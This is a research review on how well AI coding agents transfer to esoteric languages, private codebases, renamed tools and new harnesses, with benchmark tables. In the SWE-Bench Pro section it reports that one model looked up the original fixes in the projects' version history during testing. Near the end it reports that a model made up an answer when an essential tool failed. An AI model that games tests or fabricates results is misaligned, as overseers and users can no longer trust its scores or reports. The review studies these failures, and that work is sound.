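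Shi's benchmark of 170 refactoring tasks shows how much the size of a job can matter. In each task, an agent has to restructure existing code without changing what the program does. The tasks come from real projects in seven languages and change an average of 11.5 files. The largest is a change to NASA flight software in C++, in which the original developers changed 244 files. Experts rewrote every task description and removed tests that rejected correct solutions, yet the best model solved only 41.2% of the tasks. Failed attempts typically changed too few files. An agent could write every line correctly in an unfamiliar language and still fail this way. Fable 5.2 came out after the study, so 41.2% is not the current limit.

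### Languages with little public code

Models have seen a great deal of Rust and Scala, though less than Python. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) instead tests them on esoteric languages, which people invent as puzzles or jokes. Hardly anyone uses these languages for real work, so AI developers have little reason to train models on them. The researchers counted 684,596 GitHub projects labelled as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck, 125 as Whitespace, 86 as Befunge-98, 25 as Unlambda and 11 as Shakespeare.

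Brainfuck has eight commands and no variables. A program works on a row of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255, and can change only the cell that its pointer is on. The commands `>` and `<` move the pointer, `+` and `-` change the cell by one, `,` reads a character into the cell and `.` prints it. Anything between square brackets repeats until the current cell is zero. This program adds two inputs:

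`,>,<[->+<]>.`

The program reads one character into the first cell and another into the second. Its loop moves the first number into the second cell one unit at a time, and then it prints the result. Given the digits 3 and 4, it prints the letter g, because computers store those digits as the character codes 51 and 52, which add up to 103, the code for g. To print 7, the program would need 48 more minus signs before the final dot. For sums above 9, it would also need a routine that splits a number into digits.

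In Befunge-98, a program is a grid, and a pointer crosses it in the direction set by the last arrow:

```
>&&v
@.+<
```

The pointer reads two numbers along the top row, turns down at the `v` and comes back along the bottom row, where it adds the numbers, prints the sum and stops. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. A Shakespeare program is a play whose characters do arithmetic through dialogue.

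Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 standard programming exercises, such as adding two numbers or finding the longest rising sequence in a list, and gave five models full documentation of each language. The best models solved all 80 in Python and in JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, the best score for a single response was 8.8%, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98 after seeing three worked examples. When the researchers ran its programs and let it correct them up to five times, it reached 11.2%, the highest score in any esoteric language, while no model solved any exercise in Whitespace.

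The models failed in two ways. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 usually wrote valid programs that did the wrong thing, for example by leaving the pointer one cell off. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70 to 100% of its programs broke the language's rules and could not run. Worked examples raised accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. Sharma and Chopra contrast this with Wang and colleagues' earlier work on Pyth, a language derived from Python, in which examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%. Examples may help mainly when the new language resembles one the model can already write.

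The drop from 100% to 11.2% does not by itself show a failure to generalise beyond the training distribution, because a harder test also lowers scores, as it did with the re-created ImageNet test. The inventors of these languages made them hard on purpose, and even an experienced programmer with a manual would work much more slowly in Brainfuck than in Python.

### Agents that can run and revise their programs

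The results were very different when models could work as agents. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested six agents on the same 80 exercises in four of the languages. Each agent worked through a language in one long session, where it could write files, run programs without limit and keep what it had written for later exercises. It could make up to three submissions per exercise, and after each one it learned only how many of six hidden tests the program had passed. An exercise counted as solved if one submission passed all six.

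The table gives the percentage of exercises solved, with each agent's score on SWE-bench Verified for comparison. "Xhigh" is a setting that makes GPT-5.4 reason at great length.

| Agent | SWE-bench Verified | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 78.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 |
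| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2 | 100 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0 | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 |

Agents that scored within seven points of each other on Python repairs were up to 88 points apart here. Two further sessions for each agent and language gave similar results, as did running the two strongest agents in different agent software. The score for Kimi K2.5 is less certain than the others because the paper's list of settings identifies the model as kimi-k2-thinking, an earlier model.

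The contrast arises partly because SWE-bench Verified is a weak benchmark. The audit that Shi's team cites found faulty tests in nearly 60% of the tasks that models had failed to solve, which makes it hard for a better agent to score higher. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, ranked the six agents in nearly the same order as the esoteric languages did. The rank correlation is 0.89, compared with 0.60 for SWE-bench Verified, though six agents are too few for a precise estimate. Some familiar benchmarks may therefore predict performance in an unfamiliar language reasonably well, particularly if they also require an agent to try things and respond to the results.

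### How the strong agents did it

When working in Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents mostly wrote Python programs to generate the code instead of writing it directly. Nothing in their instructions suggested this technique, which is called metaprogramming.

The adding program above shows why this helps. Its loop, `[->+<]`, works only because the two cells are next to each other. If they are three cells apart, the loop has to be `[->>>+<<<]`, and each later change to the layout means recounting the arrows. An agent can instead write a Python function that takes the names of two cells, looks up their positions and prints the right number of arrows. It can write similar functions for comparing numbers or printing them in decimal, and combine them into longer programs. It then runs the Brainfuck, and if the output is wrong, it corrects the Python function and regenerates the program.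 The functions stay in the workspace, so later exercises take less work.

Opus 4.6 switched to this method during its Brainfuck session. On the fourth exercise, it wrote a 1,884-character program by hand that failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a Python generator, which produced a 24,500-character program that passed all six tests.

To test whether the method caused the success, Sharma and colleagues prohibited it and made the agents write Brainfuck directly. Opus 4.6 fell from 64 solved exercises to 27, and GPT-5.4 xhigh fell from 79 to 29. Both also did much worse in Befunge-98. The method also worked with generators written in languages other than Python. Opus solved 63 exercises with JavaScript and 55 with Rust, while GPT-5.4 solved 77 with JavaScript and 79 with Rust.

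Combining the two papers gives a rough idea of how much each freedom was worth to GPT-5.4 xhigh in Brainfuck.

| Way of working | Exercises solved out of 80 |
|---|---|
| One response, with documentation | 2 |
| Up to five rounds of correction after running the program | 5 |
| Agent that has to write Brainfuck directly | 29 |
| Agent that may write generators | 79 |

The model was the same throughout. The third row differs from the second in several ways, since the agent could run as many trials as it wanted and also keep notes and code from earlier exercises.

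### Advice and ready-made code

The weaker agents might have failed because they never thought of writing a generator. Sharma and colleagues tested this by giving three of them written advice, based mainly on Opus's sessions, to use a generator, build reusable parts, test locally and regenerate a faulty part rather than patch the output. In a second condition, the agents also received a library of working Python functions for tasks such as assigning cells and printing numbers. The library contained no solved exercises or test answers. The table gives the number of exercises solved out of 80.

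| Agent | Brainfuck: alone | With advice | With library | Befunge-98: alone | With advice | With library |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Advice made little difference. With the library, Sonnet matched Opus in Brainfuck and beat Opus's score of 64 in Befunge-98. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could evidently use the library's functions but had trouble writing such functions themselves, while Haiku could do little even with working functions. The researchers drew the library from sessions on the same 80 exercises, so it may have suited them unusually well and might help less with exercises that need other functions.

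More trial runs did not make up for the difference between the models either. The researchers limited the agents to 3, 5, 15 or 30 runs per exercise and compared the results with those from unlimited runs. Opus solved more exercises in both languages as the limit rose. Sonnet improved only in Befunge-98, and Haiku stayed near the bottom at every limit. Opus also solved all of the first 20 Befunge-98 exercises with about half as many tokens as Sonnet used, because it had found a reusable method early.

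### Whether a detour through Python is transfer

Brainfuck is rare in training data but not absent, since it has public documentation, interpreters and thousands of sample programs. Sharma and colleagues accept that they can't inspect the commercial models' training data, and they don't claim that the languages were new to the models. The technique of writing programs that produce other programs is even less new. Programmers have long used it, and every compiler does the same.

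This is consistent with the view that gains follow the training data. The strongest agents did best when they could turn a Brainfuck exercise into a Python one, and they solved little more than a third of the exercises when they had to work only in Brainfuck. On this reading, the agents improved at Python programming, and the improvement carried over to Brainfuck because a program can translate one language into the other. Gains in English can't carry over to Yoruba this way, because nobody can quickly write an exact translator between them.

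The agents' results do not fit a simple version of that view, in which success depends on how much code a language has online. The six agents averaged 35% in Brainfuck, which has by far the most public code of the four languages, and 84% in Whitespace, which has a sixteenth as many projects. Single responses had shown the opposite pattern, with some success in Brainfuck and none in Whitespace. Once an agent can run its programs, how awkward a language is seems to matter more than how rare it is. An agent can learn the rules of Whitespace by experiment, but Brainfuck programs remain hard to write even once the rules are known.

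People who think gains are broad can point out that a user who asks for a working program gets one, however the agent produces it. They can also point out that GPT-5.4 xhigh solved 29 exercises by writing the programs directly, without a generator, which is many more than it could have solved from memory in one response. They would have more trouble explaining why Kimi and Haiku, with similar scores in Python, got so little from the same tools. They would have to argue that SWE-bench Verified is a poor measure of general ability, and the Terminal-Bench ranking partly supports this.

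These experiments most strongly support the view that models mainly get better at learning on the job. Without retraining, GPT-5.4 went from writing almost no correct programs to getting almost all of them right. Feedback alone did not produce this improvement, since Haiku had the same interpreter and unlimited trials but did not improve as much. An agent also has to turn what it learns into reusable tools, and written advice did not give the weaker agents that ability.

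None of the studies tests successive versions of one model on a rare language, so they compare strong and weak agents rather than measuring progress. A transfer ratio calculated across agents would be meaningless. For example, GPT-5.4 xhigh scores 5.2 points higher than GPT-5.4 mini on SWE-bench Verified, but its average score on esoteric languages is 67.2 points higher, a ratio of about 13.

The detour requires an interpreter that the agent can run freely and a clear way to tell whether the output is right. If a company's private language meets these conditions, a strong agent may need very little training data in it. A language is harder if its rules exist only in its users' habits, because its interpreter will run code that those users would reject. The detour may also produce code that people can't maintain by hand. A programmer who inherits the 24,500-character Brainfuck program would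 need the Python generator to make even a small change.

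## Transfer across organisations

Most companies write their software in common languages such as Python and Java, so a model can usually work in a new company's language, but it was not trained on the company's own code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a large organisation's code as many repositories (stores of project files and their history) that depend on each other and use several languages and separate build tools. No single account can open all of the code, and the full tests take too long to run after every change. Jarmak treats the transfer of results from one public repository to such an organisation as an assumption to test.

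Conventions also differ between organisations, and many are unwritten. One company writes 3 April as 03/04 and another as 04/03. One team accepts any code change that passes the tests, while another rejects changes that add a new library. The mix of work may differ too. A payments company, for example, may need more security fixes.

### A sepsis predictor in new hospitals

Hospitals had this problem before coding agents existed. Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software to many American hospitals, supplied a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so random guessing would score 0.5.

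*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold examined, the model raised an alarm in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alarms were correct. Some of the drop from Epic's own results may come from the definition of sepsis, since Wong's team used clinical criteria and Epic had relied on billing codes.

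Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023) compared the performance of Epic's sepsis model at nine hospitals in a single network and found AUCs from 0.55 to 0.73. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) found that the model did little better than chance when they counted only predictions made before doctors had begun to suspect sepsis. It had apparently been relying on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as the tests they ordered, and test-ordering habits differ between hospitals. In 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had revised the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

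### Public and private code

The best-known comparison of AI agents on public and private code is *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), from the data company Scale AI. It has 1,865 tasks drawn from the histories of 41 software projects. In each task, an agent gets a codebase and a written request, and its changes have to pass a set of tests. Scale published 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects and kept back 858 from 12 others, to check later whether developers had tuned their models to the published ones. The remaining 276 tasks come from the private code of 18 startups, and Scale releases scores on these but not the code.

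The table compares successive models from three developers. The 2025 scores, used as the starting figures for Claude and GPT, come from Scale Labs' results page for the benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro*. The later private scores come from Morph's *SWE-bench Pro*. Morph sells coding models and copied the scores from Scale's private leaderboard in September 2026.

| Change of model | Public score | Private score | Level gap | Transfer ratio |
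|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Muse Spark to Muse Spark 1.1 | 55.0 → 61.5 | 44.7 → 51.5 | 10.3 → 10.0 | 1.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.6 | 22.7 → 51.9 | 17.8 → 47.1 | 4.9 → 4.8 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 | 23.1 → 59.1 | 14.9 → 43.4 | 8.2 → 15.7 | 0.79 |

Every model did worse on private code, but most of the gains carried over. The ratios are rough because the newer private scores have a margin of error of about ±6 points, and Muse Spark's private gain is about that large. Scale also changed its harness between the older and newer Claude and GPT scores, which probably raised the figures in both columns.

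Morph lists a much larger drop for GPT-5, 27 points, by comparing a score of 41.8% on public code with 14.9% on private code. According to Deng and colleagues, the public score is for high reasoning effort and the private score is for medium effort. Scale Labs originally paired the 14.9% with a public score of 23.1%, a drop of about 8 points.

The newest models have no scores on the private set. In September 2026, Scale released a checked 642-task version of the public set, and by October Scale Labs listed three models above 99% on it. The public tasks can no longer distinguish the best models from one another, and nobody outside Scale can tell how much lower those models would score on the startups' code.

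### Unfamiliar code or harder tasks

The startups' tasks may simply be harder, with vaguer requests, messier code or stricter tests. The drop from public to private scores mixes this difficulty with unfamiliarity. A matched private set would separate them. For each public task, it would contain a private one in the same language, with a similar size of change, equally detailed instructions and equally strict tests. Engineers who knew neither codebase could then attempt a sample from each set, to confirm that the two were equally hard. The remaining difference is the inflation gap:

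inflation gap = public score − matched private score

Suppose a model scores 60% on public tasks, 45% on the available private tasks and 55% on matched private ones. The 5-point drop from public to matched private tasks is the inflation gap, and the other 10 points are lost because the available private tasks are harder. Deng and colleagues describe the 858 held-out tasks as mirroring the public set, but don't say the same of the startups' tasks. The held-out tasks can't replace a matched private set, because they come from open-source projects that models may have seen in training.

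GPT-5.4 scored 15.7 points lower on private code than on public code, while Opus 4.6 scored 4.8 points lower on the same two sets of tasks and in the same harness. If the private tasks were only harder, two models of similar skill should lose similar amounts. The 10.9-point difference between the drops has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it is probably real but could be small. GPT-5.4 may have benefited more from familiarity with the public projects, or the startups' kinds of software may have suited Opus 4.6 better.

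A positive inflation gap can arise without cheating. For example, a model that knows the web framework Django from its training data will be useful to a company that builds on Django, but that knowledge won't help it with code that only the company has.

### Faults in the public tasks

OpenAI helped make SWE-Bench Pro a standard by recommending it in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026). The company stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified because models had seen its problems in training. It withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro later that year, after auditing that benchmark's public tasks.

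In the audit described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, and software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI's final estimate was that about 30% of the 731 tasks were broken. Some tests required details that were not in the request, others were so lax that an incomplete solution could pass, and some requests were misleading. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found between 15% and 24% of the tasks unsolvable, partly because some tests required the exact class names in the original solution.

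Such faults increase the advantage an agent gains from contamination. An agent that has seen the original solution knows the class name, while an equally skilled agent that hasn't seen it fails. The best public score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones to reach 80.3%. Lax tests could account for many of those passes, but the engineers found them to be the main fault in only 9.4% of all tasks.

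Agents could also look up some answers during the test. Morph describes a March 2026 report that the test environments included each project's full version history, which contained the original fix. Opus 4.6 looked up the fix in 21 of 100 tasks when it ran in mini-swe-agent, the harness behind the newer scores in the table above. The harness's maintainers closed the report within a week, but Scale has not said which version it used. If the startups' environments had the same flaw, the private scores are too high as well.

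OpenAI did not audit the private tasks. If they contain more faults than the public ones, the extra faults explain part of the drop.

### Memorised projects

Researchers can measure the value of familiarity more directly by disguising a project that is familiar to a model. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) first tested what models had memorised about SWE-bench Verified. They revealed each problem description a piece at a time, without any code, and checked whether the model produced details it had not yet been given. Every model did this for more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled parts of the actual fix or its tests for more than 18%.

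The researchers then reworded the problem descriptions, renamed files, functions and classes, reordered the code, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing its behaviour. For example, `QuerySet`, a well-known class in Django, might become `LedgerSuite`. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved.

| Model | Original project | Disguised project | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
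| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 36.2 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 46.8 | 35.6 | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 66.8 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7 | 42.3 | 14.4 |

Gemini's drop may be the largest because the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorisation. In the three models they tested on each change separately, new names reduced performance the most, and a rewritten problem description reduced it little or not at all. Agents spent more than 80% of their extra steps navigating the codebase. In one Django task, an agent took 217 steps instead of 37 to reach the same fix.

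New names might also lower scores because they are misleading, as when `QuerySet`, which tells a reader something about what the class does, becomes `LedgerSuite`. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4 mini's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.3%) with or without the disguise, which suggests that the names had mattered earlier because the model remembered them. But a drop in the same proportion as before would have been only four or five tasks, so a larger set of new tasks would be more convincing.

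A company's own code resembles these disguised projects in that its names are new to the model. The drops of 6 to 14 points therefore roughly indicate how much these models, most of them small, benefit from familiarity with famous projects. DeepSeek's model, which explored the most, had the smallest drop. That fits the view that models get better at learning as they work, although it also used 3.5 times as much input text on the disguised projects as on the originals.

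### Similar projects, different results

The agent that does best on one project may not do best on another with the same purpose. *ISO-Bench* (Nangia, Mishra et al., 2026) tested how well agents could speed up vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running large language models. An attempt succeeded if the agent worked on the right bottleneck and its code was about as fast as the human expert's, or faster.

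| Agent and model | vLLM (39 tasks) | SGLang (15 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.2% | 26.7% |
| TRAE, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.2% | 80.0% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5 | 20.5% | 80.0% |
| TRAE, GPT-5 | 17.9% | 86.7% |

The ranking of the agents reversed almost completely between the two projects. Claude Code was best on vLLM and worst on SGLang, where it solved 4 of 15 tasks and the other agents solved 12 or 13. The samples are small, but chance alone is unlikely to produce differences this large in opposite directions. Claude Code found the right bottleneck in 12 of the SGLang tasks but usually failed to write a fast enough fix. A company that chose an agent by its results on one of these projects would have chosen badly for the other.

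If gains follow the training data, agents should do best on popular projects, which appear more often on the web. Sehgal, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FORMULACODE* with 108 tasks in speeding up scientific Python software. They divided the projects into five groups by number of GitHub stars, which users award, and compared each agent's speed-up with an expert's. The table averages the agents' results for each of two harnesses. Zero means the agents matched the experts, and −0.05 means roughly that an expert made the code 10% faster and the agent 5%.

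| Popularity of project | Terminus 2 (four models) | OpenHands (three models) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Second fifth | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Middle fifth | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fourth fifth | −0.28 | −0.07 |
| Highest fifth | −0.03 | 0.00 |

Agents did somewhat worse on the least popular projects than on those just above them, as the training-data view predicts. But they did worst on the second most popular group, mainly in one harness. Sehgal and colleagues suggest that people had already made the easy improvements in those projects, since the experts also gained least there. Agents did not do consistently worse on tasks newer than the models' training data. GitHub popularity is evidently a poor predictor of how well an agent will do on a particular codebase.

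Projects also differ in how people receive an agent's work. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, studied about 26,000 pull requests that agents had opened in 392 public repositories by July 2025. A pull request is a proposed change that someone, or an automatic rule, accepts or rejects. Russo split the variation in the logarithm of the waiting time into a part between repositories, τ², and a part within them, σ². After allowing for the change, the agent and known features of the repository, the share between repositories was

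τ² / (τ² + σ²) = 0.39.

About two fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests waited depended on the repository. In the 280 repositories that also had enough human contributions to compare, the variance between repositories was 1.76 times as large for agents as for people. Where a typical wait is several hours, an agent's pull request waits about 2.8 times as long in a repository one standard deviation slower than average as in an average one, and a person's waits about 2.2 times as long.

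Waiting time is a weak indicator of quality, and more than half of the merged agent pull requests went through within six minutes, many with no recorded review. But rejections showed the same pattern, so an agent's average acceptance rate is a weak predictor of its rate at any one organisation. Russo could not test whether written rules for agents explain the difference, because too few projects had them.

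### Work that maintainers and clients would accept

Companies often need more from a code change than passing tests. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, evaluates whether a project's maintainers would merge a change. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing FrontierCode* that it aims to measure code quality as well as correctness. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the maintainers' criteria include correct behaviour, intact existing features, clean style and adherence to the project's own conventions.

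Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) added projects and kinds of work, such as security fixes, and made the tasks larger. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1. Six models scored between 47.0% and 54.6% on version 1.1, but between 23.9% and 45.5% on the new version. Claude Opus 5.5 lost 9 points, while SWE-2 lost 26 and fell from third place to last. Models with similar scores on one set of projects can therefore score very differently on larger tasks with stricter reviewers.

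In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. A solution that fails an essential criterion scores zero, and any other solution scores the weighted total of the criteria it meets. Because a change can earn partial credit, the score is not the percentage of changes that maintainers would merge. The projects are also open source, so a model may have learned their conventions in training, whereas a private company's conventions are available only in its files and from its staff.

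The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring whether agents' work would meet outside clients' standards. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis (Mazeika et al., 2025). An agent gets the client's brief and files, and people judge whether its work is at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. A year later, Scale Labs listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 17.9%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

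An increase this large on such varied work is good evidence that progress extends well beyond coding tests. It is less clear how much of the increase is transfer, because developers can see which kinds of project freelancers sell and build similar ones for training, as Surge AI did with office tasks. The index also leaves out much of what makes working in a new organisation difficult. Each brief comes with the necessary files, whereas a new employee often has to find out which files matter, whom to ask and what the manager disliked about the last version.

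### One assistant in several companies

Trials inside companies measure AI's effect on real work. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2024) combines three experiments at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed large manufacturer. The experiments gave randomly chosen developers access to GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type. The 95% intervals below are calculated from the published standard errors.

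| Company | Change in completed pull requests | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | +27% | +2% to +53% |
| Accenture | +18% | −19% to +55% |
| Unnamed company | +54% | −30% to +138% |
| All three combined | +26% | +6% to +46% |

The estimates range from 18% to 54%, but their intervals overlap so much that the true effect could be the same everywhere. The experiments, with 4,867 developers in total, could show that the assistant helped on average but not where it helped most. A company deciding whether to buy the tool would therefore learn little about its own likely gain. The experiments also date from 2022 and 2023, before agents could complete whole tasks.

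Russo cites a study that found the opposite in another setting, where AI tools slowed down experienced developers working on mature code they knew well. The tools also differed, so the setting may not be the only cause.

AI laboratories' reports about their own staff are weaker evidence still. The staff know their models' faults unusually well and can use versions that nobody else has. A laboratory can also train its next model on its own code and tools, so gains seen inside the laboratory may reflect better coverage of its own work rather than general progress.

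Faster coding speeds up an organisation only to the extent that coding was limiting its pace. If coding takes 30% of the time on a project and AI makes it three times as fast, the project takes 80% as long as before, a 1.25-fold speed-up. A laboratory that spends most of its time waiting for experiments to run will gain less than a company with a long list of small features to build.

In October 2026, the technology site Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that Google DeepMind had found no significant acceleration in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment.

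In late November, however, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless much changed within weeks or they refer to different things. Neither compares similar teams with and without AI, as the Copilot trials did, so they don't provide a figure that other employers could plan with.

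### Training on an organisation's own code

An organisation can also train a model on its own code, much as Epic advised hospitals to do with patient data. Any improvement would count as coverage rather than transfer under the definitions used here, but the organisation may not care about the difference.

*SERA* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a cheap way to make training examples from a codebase that has few tests. A strong model starts from a randomly chosen function, makes a change, and writes a request that might have led to it. The model then tries to carry out the request from scratch, and the method keeps attempts that change enough of the same lines as the first change. Models with 32 billion parameters, trained on about 8,000 such examples from a single project, slightly outperformed the much larger model that generated the examples on Django and on SymPy, a mathematics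 library.

*SWE-Spot* (2026) takes the idea further with models of only 4 billion parameters. Each model is trained in depth on one project through several kinds of exercise, rather than on the same kind of task across many projects. On the projects they were trained on, these models beat open models up to eight times their size. The researchers argue that small models are bad at working out an unfamiliar codebase during a task, so they benefit from learning it beforehand.

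Both teams used public projects, some of which the original models had probably seen in pretraining. The methods might help more on private code, because the model has more to learn, or they might help less, because it has no prior knowledge to build on. The methods require computing power, staff who can train models and repeated training as the code changes. A company that uses a commercial model may find it easier to write its conventions in a file that the agent reads at the start of each task.

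Code also leaves out some of what a newcomer has to learn. It contains the changes that reviewers accepted, but seldom those they rejected or their reasons. A model trained on the finished code may copy a pattern that the team has already decided to abandon, unless its training data or written instructions also include the team's discussion of that decision.

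## Transfer across tools, agent software and library versions

An agent deployed at a new company often has to work with new tools as well as new code. The company's calendar program may have different commands, it may run the model in different agent software, and its projects may depend on library versions that are rare in the training data. The job often stays the same, so these changes can show how much of an agent's skill depends on familiar tools.

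### One step of an agent

A language model produces only text, and the harness turns that text into actions. At each step, the harness sends the model the task, a list of tools with their names, descriptions and arguments, and a record of the previous steps. The model replies with a tool call, such as a request to open a file. The harness interprets the call, runs the tool and adds the result to the record. If the record grows too long, the harness may summarise it or cut parts of it, so the harness also affects how much information about earlier steps the model receives.

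Harnesses differ a great deal in these details. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, examined the source code of 13 coding agents and found between 0 and 37 tools and seven strategies for shortening the record. The harness mini-SWE-agent offers only a command line and never shortens the record, so a long run ends when the record no longer fits. Its instructions and tool definitions take up about 800 tokens at each step, compared with 16,600 in Claude Code, according to Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*

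A model can come to depend on familiar details at every point in this loop. It may pick tools by name without reading their descriptions, write calls in a format that another harness can't interpret, or rely on a planning stage that another harness lacks.

### Renamed tools

Suppose an agent has learned to pay refunds with the call `refund(order, amount)`. A new shop uses `issue_credit(order_id, cents)` instead, and a customer is owed €20 for order 417. The agent sends `refund(417, 20)` and gets an error that lists `issue_credit` as the only available tool. A poor agent repeats the old call until it runs out of steps. A better one reads the tool's description, sees that the amount is in cents and sends `issue_credit(417, 2000)`. An agent that reads the error but not the description may send `issue_credit(417, 20)`, which gives the customer only 20 cents and produces no error.

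Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, observed agents repeating old calls in this way. They renamed the actions in 16 simulated environments, using synonyms in one version and meaningless symbols in another, without changing the descriptions or the actions' effects. When they changed `click` to `press` in WebShop, a simulated online shop, one agent kept sending `click` even though the replies listed the valid actions.

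Models trained to imitate recorded runs by a stronger model were affected most. One version of AgentLM, an older open model trained this way, fell from 61.2 to 4.4 in WebShop with synonyms and to 3.1 with symbols. GPT-3.5, which had no such training, scored higher with the new names than with the old ones. But GPT-5-mini, a newer commercial model, also fell sharply with symbols, from 36.2 to 1.3.

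Gu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on recorded runs and tested it before and after. The scores below for new names are averages of the synonym and symbol versions.

| Environment | Original names | New names | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 10.8 → 86.4 | 13.9 → 82.6 | 0.91 |
| SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory) | 60.1 → 86.2 | 53.0 → 63.3 | 0.39 |
| ALFWorld (a simulated household) | 46.0 → 51.0 | 49.5 → 37.0 | −2.50 |

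In the shop, almost all of the gain carried over to the new names. In the household, training improved results with the old names but made them worse with the new ones. An ordinary benchmark would have shown progress in all three.

Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, trained models to depend less on names. They replaced each tool's name with a label such as `function_01`, showed the model the same task under different labels, and penalised it for choosing differently. If p(a) is the probability of choosing tool a under the changed labels and q(a) the probability under the original ones, the penalty is

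D = Σ p(a) log (p(a) / q(a)).

The penalty is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. If a model choosing between two tools picks the right one 90% of the time under the original labels but only 50% under the changed labels, the penalty is about 0.51.

A smaller AgentLM's WebShop score had dropped from 78.9 to 5.5 when the researchers renamed WebShop's two actions. After this training, it scored 76.0 with the same new names, but it still scored zero when they swapped the two names, so that each suggested the other action. The method therefore needs extra software that replaces the names before the model sees them.

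The researchers also tested function calls with misspelt requests, misleading extra tools or cheaper alternatives to the usual tool. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised a small Qwen model's accuracy from 63.7% to 73.3% on the original tasks, but only from 33.9% to 40.6% on the altered ones. Training on varied tool lists, with names replaced by labels, raised accuracy on the altered tasks to 54.2%, and adding the penalty raised it to 56.1%. Most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning therefore came from the variety and the labels. All the models in these experiments had at most 9 billion parameters.

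### Errors that help and changes without errors

Whether an agent recovers from a change depends partly on how it learned to treat error messages. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained one 7-billion-parameter model in two ways, then showed it error messages that marked a tool as obsolete and named a replacement. After reinforcement learning, the model switched tools. After supervised training, it often treated the error as a successful result and carried on, and its accuracy was 45 points lower than on unchanged tasks.

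The supervised examples had contained only successful calls, so the model had never needed to react to an error. When the researchers added examples of unexpected messages and correct responses, the performance loss shrank to about 5 points. Those examples included redirections to other tools, so the improvement is better evidence that the training covered these situations than that the model's skill transferred to new ones. When an essential tool failed and no alternative existed, the model trained with reinforcement learning recognised the failure but made up an answer anyway, probably because every task in its training had been solvable.

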